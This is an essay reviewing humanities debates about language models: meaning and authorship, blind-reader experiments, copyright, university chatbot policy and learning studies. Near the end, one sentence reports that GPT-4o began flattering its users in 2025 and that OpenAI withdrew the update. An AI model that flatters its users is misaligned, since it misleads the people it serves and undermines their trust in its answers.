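Katz finds a further difficulty in ordinary student essays. A student's first aim is to complete the assignment and get a decent grade, so the opinions in the essay may be a guess at what the teacher counts as a strong argument. The teacher may see better than the student how the student came to write what they did. Katz asks what sort of intention this is, if the person who has it would not recognise it.

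Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate what a sentence means from what somebody means by it. The chatbot's letter to Ruth has only the first kind of meaning. Even Underwood makes this distinction when he isn't discussing theory. In *The marionette theater of AI*, he compares social-media bots to puppets and says that their wry remarks should hurt no one, because they "didn't mean anything by it". Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, also takes a middle position. She grants that models calculate meaning, but argues that this calculation has a fundamentally different place in the world from human language, despite their surface similarity.

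### Goodlad's reply

Goodlad thinks that critics who see their own theory at work in language models have misremembered it. In her account, Derrida objected to Saussure's split between langue and parole and turned toward parole in its written form, with all its uncertainty. American deconstructionists of the 1980s, she says, instead followed an older habit of close reading, treating selected literary works as self-contained langues and forgetting that somebody had written them. She calls what remains "legacy poststructuralism" and thinks it has left critics squeamish about saying that people mean things, even though they teach students that the process of writing matters more than the product.

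She is right that a model is not langue, the idealised system of a language, because its training data is parole, a large record of what particular people wrote. Weatherby concedes part of this when he says that nobody has access to the whole system and that models only offer a far larger part of it than anyone had before.

Her reading of Derrida is less secure. She quotes his phrase about the "intention of saying something meaningful" from a 1971 lecture, "Signature Event Context", and takes him to mean that communication depends on people who have that intention. But in the lecture, Derrida lists this intention among the things that can be absent. He is arguing that writing must stay readable when its author has died or no longer stands behind it, and he calls the written mark "a sort of machine" that goes on working without its maker. He does add that intention keeps a place, though it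 no longer governs everything. Both sides can therefore quote him, but that page supports Underwood's side more.

Her main opponents don't rely on Derrida either. Underwood's forum piece is based on Saussure, Barthes and Foucault, and Weatherby told Manley that Derrida had misread Saussure.

### What blind readers preferred

Experiments with readers address a different question, how good the writing is. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 writers from postgraduate creative writing programmes competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. One task was to write a passage from *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* in the voice of its author, Ottessa Moshfegh. 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which came from a person. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, the experts preferred the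 human passage 82.7 per cent of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the machine's passage 62 per cent of the time. The lay judges preferred the machine's passages in both rounds. In later interviews, writers who learned that they had chosen the machine's work said they had lost confidence in their own taste.

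This counts against Goodlad's comment to University of California Press that people in the reading and writing disciplines mostly have good instincts about the limits of chatbots, and know that polish cannot replace an unusual voice. The task was to imitate an author's voice, and trained writers preferred the machine's work. But the task favoured the models, because the writers had to give up their own voices, while the fine-tuned models had been trained on every book by the author they were imitating. A short imitation is also weak evidence of whether a model could invent a voice worth imitating, or sustain one for 300 pages.

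No result could have settled whether the machine meant anything. The marks on Knapp and Michaels' beach match Wordsworth's poem letter for letter, so judges who didn't know the source would score the two equally, and Knapp and Michaels would still deny that the sand held a poem. Weatherby takes people's inability to reliably tell machine prose from human prose as evidence that the machines have captured what is most essential to language. That is reasonable if language is a system of relations, but it assumes the point that Goodlad disputes. A reader may prefer a forged war diary to a genuine one, and may even be right that it is better written, but the forger still lacks the experience the diary describes.

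Whether the writer means what they write matters least in fiction. The "I" of Moshfegh's novel is not Moshfegh, and readers don't expect the narrator to do anything outside the book. A model can therefore do well at novels for reasons that would not help it with condolence letters, which readers expect the writer to mean.

Authorship is a separate matter because it includes credit and blame. Underwood admits that Barthes declared the author dead too soon. The extra training that made ChatGPT an assistant also taught it to tell its own words from the user's, and Underwood says developers thereby rebuilt a provisional "author-function". This is Foucault's term for the role an author's name plays in how a society groups and handles texts. But Foucault also argued that texts acquired authors when someone could be punished for them, and nobody can punish a chatbot. If the letter to Ruth is a cruel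 fraud, she has to look for a person or a company to blame.

American law divides the credit in a similar way. Copyright does not protect style, so Moshfegh has no claim to a passage just because it sounds like her. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not by itself make the user an author. A generated passage may therefore have no legal author, even if expert readers prefer it to a trained novelist's work.

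## What universities should do about chatbots

Little public evidence survives of who read Goodlad and Baker's essay, and most of it concerns their advice. A post on an open-education forum quotes the opening about the toddler and their advice to educators not to kill ChatGPT. A bookmark for the essay on Jack Stenner's personal website quotes only the advice. Neither adds any comment, and the forum poster regularly shares links there.

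University courses have made more use of Goodlad's later work than of the essay. In autumn 2025, students on a critical AI course in New York read the Rutgers teaching guide and two articles from her journal, but not the essay, according to CUNY Graduate Center's *Course Schedule* (2025). At the University of Maryland, Kirschenbaum and Kraus (2025), in *Reading Machines, Writing Machines*, assigned Bender, Underwood and two weeks of Weatherby, but nothing by Goodlad. The essay was two and a half years old by then, so these courses are weak evidence of how its early readers responded. It may have persuaded teachers who never cited it. But the only university guidance visibly connected to it is the Rutgers guide, which Goodlad helped to write and which includes the essay in a long reading list.

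Other humanists had also called for calm before the essay came out. By 2 February 2023, Christopher Grobe had argued in *Why I'm Not Scared of ChatGPT*, published in The Chronicle of Higher Education, that the chatbot would give people new starting points for thinking and would not replace their intelligence. The American Historical Association column followed five days later. A teacher who kept calm that spring could have taken the idea from the essay, from one of these other pieces, or from no one else at all.

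### The Rutgers guide

Goodlad turned the essay's position into advice in her July 2023 webinar for librarians. She told them "Don't panic. Educate yourself", and proposed that students approach chatbots as "researchers not consumers". Her example was a senior seminar at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where Daniel Estrada had students audit AI systems.

Goodlad and Stoerger drafted their guide the same year, with advice from Emily Bender, and colleagues have kept revising it. It is about "critical AI literacies", which means knowing how AI systems work, what they cost and harm, and how to judge claims about them. This is different from being good at using them. The version for autumn 2025 lists five things that students should learn:

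- to tell the AI of science fiction from technologies that exist;
- to understand how generative AI works, including where its training data comes from, what human labour it needs and what harm it does;
- to separate hype from useful information about new technologies;
- to tell a chatbot from a search engine, and to know the problems with using chatbots for research;
- to understand the dangers of the ELIZA effect, especially with chatbots that call themselves "I" and that companies market as companions, tutors or therapists.

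Goodlad and Stoerger write that none of this requires teachers to ban AI, police students or spread panic. They are just as critical of the view that, because chatbots are now unavoidable, teachers should concentrate on their "responsible" use. They think this approach makes teachers whitewash the harms of products that were not designed for education.

Goodlad and Stoerger leave the decision to each instructor and supply wording for the syllabus. Under one sample policy, students certify that the work is their own and that they used no unauthorised text generator. The only exception is a class exercise in which they test a model for bias. Another lets students use AI tools but makes them responsible for any errors and requires them to hand in their prompts, the output and a reflection on the results. Goodlad and Stoerger also include blunter wording from the University of Toronto that prohibits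 the tools throughout a course. They therefore accept bans in particular courses but object to banning as a general answer.

Their most persuasive argument is against a popular compromise in which a chatbot writes the first draft and the student improves it. Good editing takes judgement that people mostly acquire by writing drafts, so the compromise gives beginners the part of the work they are least ready for. Writing a good prompt may require the same judgement. Goodlad and Stoerger suggest giving marks for detailed preparatory work, specific evidence and engagement with class discussion, and fewer for grammar. They advise against relying on AI detectors, because these can mistake human writing for a machine's and some are biased against non-native speakers. A suspicious teacher can ask the student to describe how they wrote the piece.

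The guide does more to stop students overestimating the technology than underestimating it. The 2025 version says there is no evidence that generative AI improves workers' productivity. But Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already found, in a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The distinction between chatbots and search engines has also blurred, because leading chatbots now search the web and link to what they find. Students still need to check those links. Goodlad and Stoerger cite a Columbia Journalism Review test from early 2025 in which ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. Newer models may well do better, which is a reason to have students repeat such tests instead of memorising the result.

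### Refusing chatbots or building with them

Some writing teachers would go further than Goodlad and refuse generative AI altogether. In *AI is Manna for Writing Studies*, Trainor describes a movement around Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes, who think the harms are built into the technology, so careful use cannot remove them. In lecture slides, Bender (2026) similarly urges humanities scholars to "make vivid" what they do and to resist calls to use "AI" in teaching and scholarship.

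The refusers' best reason is that a chatbot polishing a student's prose tends to move it toward the kinds of English most common in its training data. When Alfred Owusu-Ansah experimented with ChatGPT, he found that its output reproduced an old imperial opposition between the Englishes of the global South and those of the North. Disclosing the prompts would not help a student whose own way of writing had disappeared from the essay. Goodlad has a similar worry about the writing subject.

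However, some students have good reasons to want standard English. A chemist writing in a third language may care much more about getting a paper accepted than about keeping her own phrasing. Goodlad and Stoerger allow for such cases. In one of their examples, an instructor lets graduate students use chatbots to correct grammar and syntax as long as they document that the research is their own.

Refusal is also hard to enforce. McIntyre and Fernandes oppose software that records how a student typed an essay, because they think it is surveillance that makes writers anxious and defensive. Their position is consistent, but without detectors or tracking, a teacher who refuses AI has to rely on supervised writing or on trust.

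Antonio Byrd, whom Trainor also discusses, accepts much of the refusers' criticism but draws a different conclusion. He argues that if models erase some kinds of English, writing classes should publish work in those kinds of English for later models to train on. But even a million students publishing 10,000 words each would produce only 10 billion words, less than a tenth of one per cent of the text that Meta used for Llama 3. The plan makes more sense for a small model trained on a collection that the students choose.

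Benjamin Breen, the historian who wrote *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, wants humanists to build their own teaching tools. With a language model's help, he made a game in which the player is an apothecary in Mexico City in the 1680s and treats patients with real recipes from the period. The game soon drifted away from history. In one session the apothecary sailed to England and had tea with Isaac Newton, who seemed delighted to have her, though the real Newton was notoriously reclusive.

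Breen's second game casts the player as the young Darwin, collecting specimens on a Galápagos island in 1835. Breen took the landscape and animals from Darwin's own writings and made it difficult to leave the island, which gave the model less room to invent things. He plans to have students read Darwin first, then play the game and make choices that show what they learned from the reading. They would still write an essay in class and discuss the reading in person.

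Breen is as worried about chatbots as many of the people who refuse them. He writes that they are "significantly damaging core aspects of the educational system" because they make effort optional, and that some students may never find out what sustained intellectual work feels like. He builds his own teaching tools because he thinks that if teachers don't, companies will sell schools worse ones. But few teachers have time to program a simulated Galápagos island, and Breen fears that AI will widen the gap between students at places like Princeton and those at underfunded schools. He and two colleagues won a federal grant for this work in January 2025, but the Trump administration cancelled it that spring.

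### What the experiments found

In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's reading of a poem helps people interpret it. They randomly assigned 400 paid online participants to work alone, with one AI interpretation on the screen, or with three. Everyone read poems by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. For each poem, they picked a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective and an element of style, and explained what each contributed. Two trained graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

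| | Average score for interpretation | Enjoyment compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 1.65 | – |
| One AI interpretation | 2.52 | Higher |
| Three AI interpretations | 2.25 | No clear difference |
| The AI's own answers | 4.00 | – |

Some of the improvement came from copying. In the group with one interpretation, 15 per cent of the answers were identical to the AI's. Leaving those out lowers the group's average to about 2.3, still well above 1.65, although the comparison is no longer fully randomised. The people who copied also enjoyed the poems least, rating them 4.96 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.12 among those whose answers overlapped little with the AI's. Copying may have reduced their enjoyment, but people who were already bored also had more reason to copy.

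These results give Breen some support, since one example seems to have helped many people without replacing their own reading. The gain in enjoyment came from people who had never taken a college humanities course. More experienced readers did not enjoy the poems more with AI, and those who were offered three interpretations felt less able to interpret the poems. One participant said the AI had answered in such depth that there was nothing left to add. These findings support Goodlad and the refusers, at least for humanities students. But Zhi and colleagues only measured whether AI helped people with the task. They did not test anyone on a new poem without it, so people may have learned nothing from the help.

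Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did make that comparison in 2024, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another had a version with teacher-designed hints and instructions not to give away answers, and a third had only their usual materials. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the group that had only their usual materials, and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as that group.

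Goodlad and Stoerger cite this experiment as showing "substantial learning loss", but only students who used the ordinary chatbot showed that loss. The experiment supports their warning about giving students a general-purpose chatbot, as well as Breen's case for teachers designing their own. It is weaker support for the idea that AI tutors will improve education, because even the tutoring version produced no clear gain once students worked without it.

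A third experiment favours the sceptics more clearly. Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 1,100 people creative tasks, some with a chatbot that answered or coached them and some without, and then had everyone work unaided. Those who had worked without a chatbot did consistently better in the unaided stage and had more original ideas on average. But these were short exercises, and a term of practice might have a different effect. None of the three experiments followed students through a writing course, which most of this dispute is about.

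### The university as a service

Bastani's ordinary chatbot and her tutoring chatbot both ran on GPT-4, but the tutoring one did no harm because people who knew the lesson had written its instructions. So a university's choice of software, and of who can adapt it, may matter more than the wording of a syllabus, and most teachers have little say in those choices.

Kirschenbaum and Raley's *AI and the University as a Service* (2024) starts from this lack of control. The title adapts the term "software as a service", which means renting programs by subscription instead of owning them. In their account, the university still provides lecturers, content and degrees, but it increasingly rents its technology, teaching platforms and support services from outside companies. Technology managers make the decisions, they say, and academics are left to carry them out.

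They imagine a company offering to film lectures so that a university can comply with disability law. The company keeps the recordings, trains its language models on them, and licenses the models back to the university. Kirschenbaum and Raley point out that an administrator at a large public university had already suggested replacing language instructors with an app. The University of Michigan launched its branded AI services in August 2023, and Arizona State University announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024.

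Kirschenbaum and Raley doubt that either criticism or new literacies can match this change, though they call both necessary and say they have argued for both and will do so again. *Critical AI*, Raley and Rhee's (2023) introduction to an issue of the journal *American Literature*, had made such an argument a year earlier, calling for technical, sociocultural and historical literacy, along with practical work in labs, archives and classrooms.

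Goodlad and Baker are also sceptical about committees, including a joint task force that Kirschenbaum sits on. The Modern Language Association and an organisation of writing teachers set it up two months after ChatGPT's release. It has published useful papers, but they are not official policy, so the organisations can respond quickly without committing themselves to anything.

Trainor reports an example of the pressure they describe from her own campus, San Francisco State, where people now ask whether writing classes need to be small if AI can give feedback. A teacher might follow every recommendation in the Rutgers guide and still lose the argument for small classes. Goodlad and Stoerger share much of this diagnosis and they write at length about technology companies competing for universities as customers, but most of their remedies are for the classroom.

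Kirschenbaum and Raley say they have no answers. They note that every contract with an outside company is still a negotiation, but doubt that academics on the right committees can hold back the change. The experiments suggest that those academics could ask a company to show, before the university renews its contract, how well students do after the tool is taken away, as Bastani's team did. This would make it harder to sell a product by pointing to better homework, though it would not settle who controls the university.

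Goodlad and Baker wanted a say in the discussions where entrepreneurs were pitching their plans. Lauren Klein and seven colleagues seek similar influence over AI research in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, which they revised in January 2026. They address a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In a review of that conference, philosophy accounted for 11 per cent of the papers and was the only humanities discipline large enough for the reviewers to count separately. Klein and her colleagues complain that people outside the humanities rarely read or cite humanists' work on AI.

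Goodlad and Baker attach a practical step to each of their eight claims. They advise researchers who want a "representative" dataset to stop looking for one and say whose perspectives their data contains. They also advise researchers to ask, before using a large model, whether a small one would do the job better, and if so to bring in experts on the subject.

Breen thinks AI companies already need this kind of expertise. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025, OpenAI first tried rewriting the model's instructions in English, but that did not fix the problem, and the company soon withdrew the update. A company can also need good prose without hiring anyone from an English department. Of Klein and her colleagues' proposals, the one about small models probably has the best chance with researchers, because it could also save them money.
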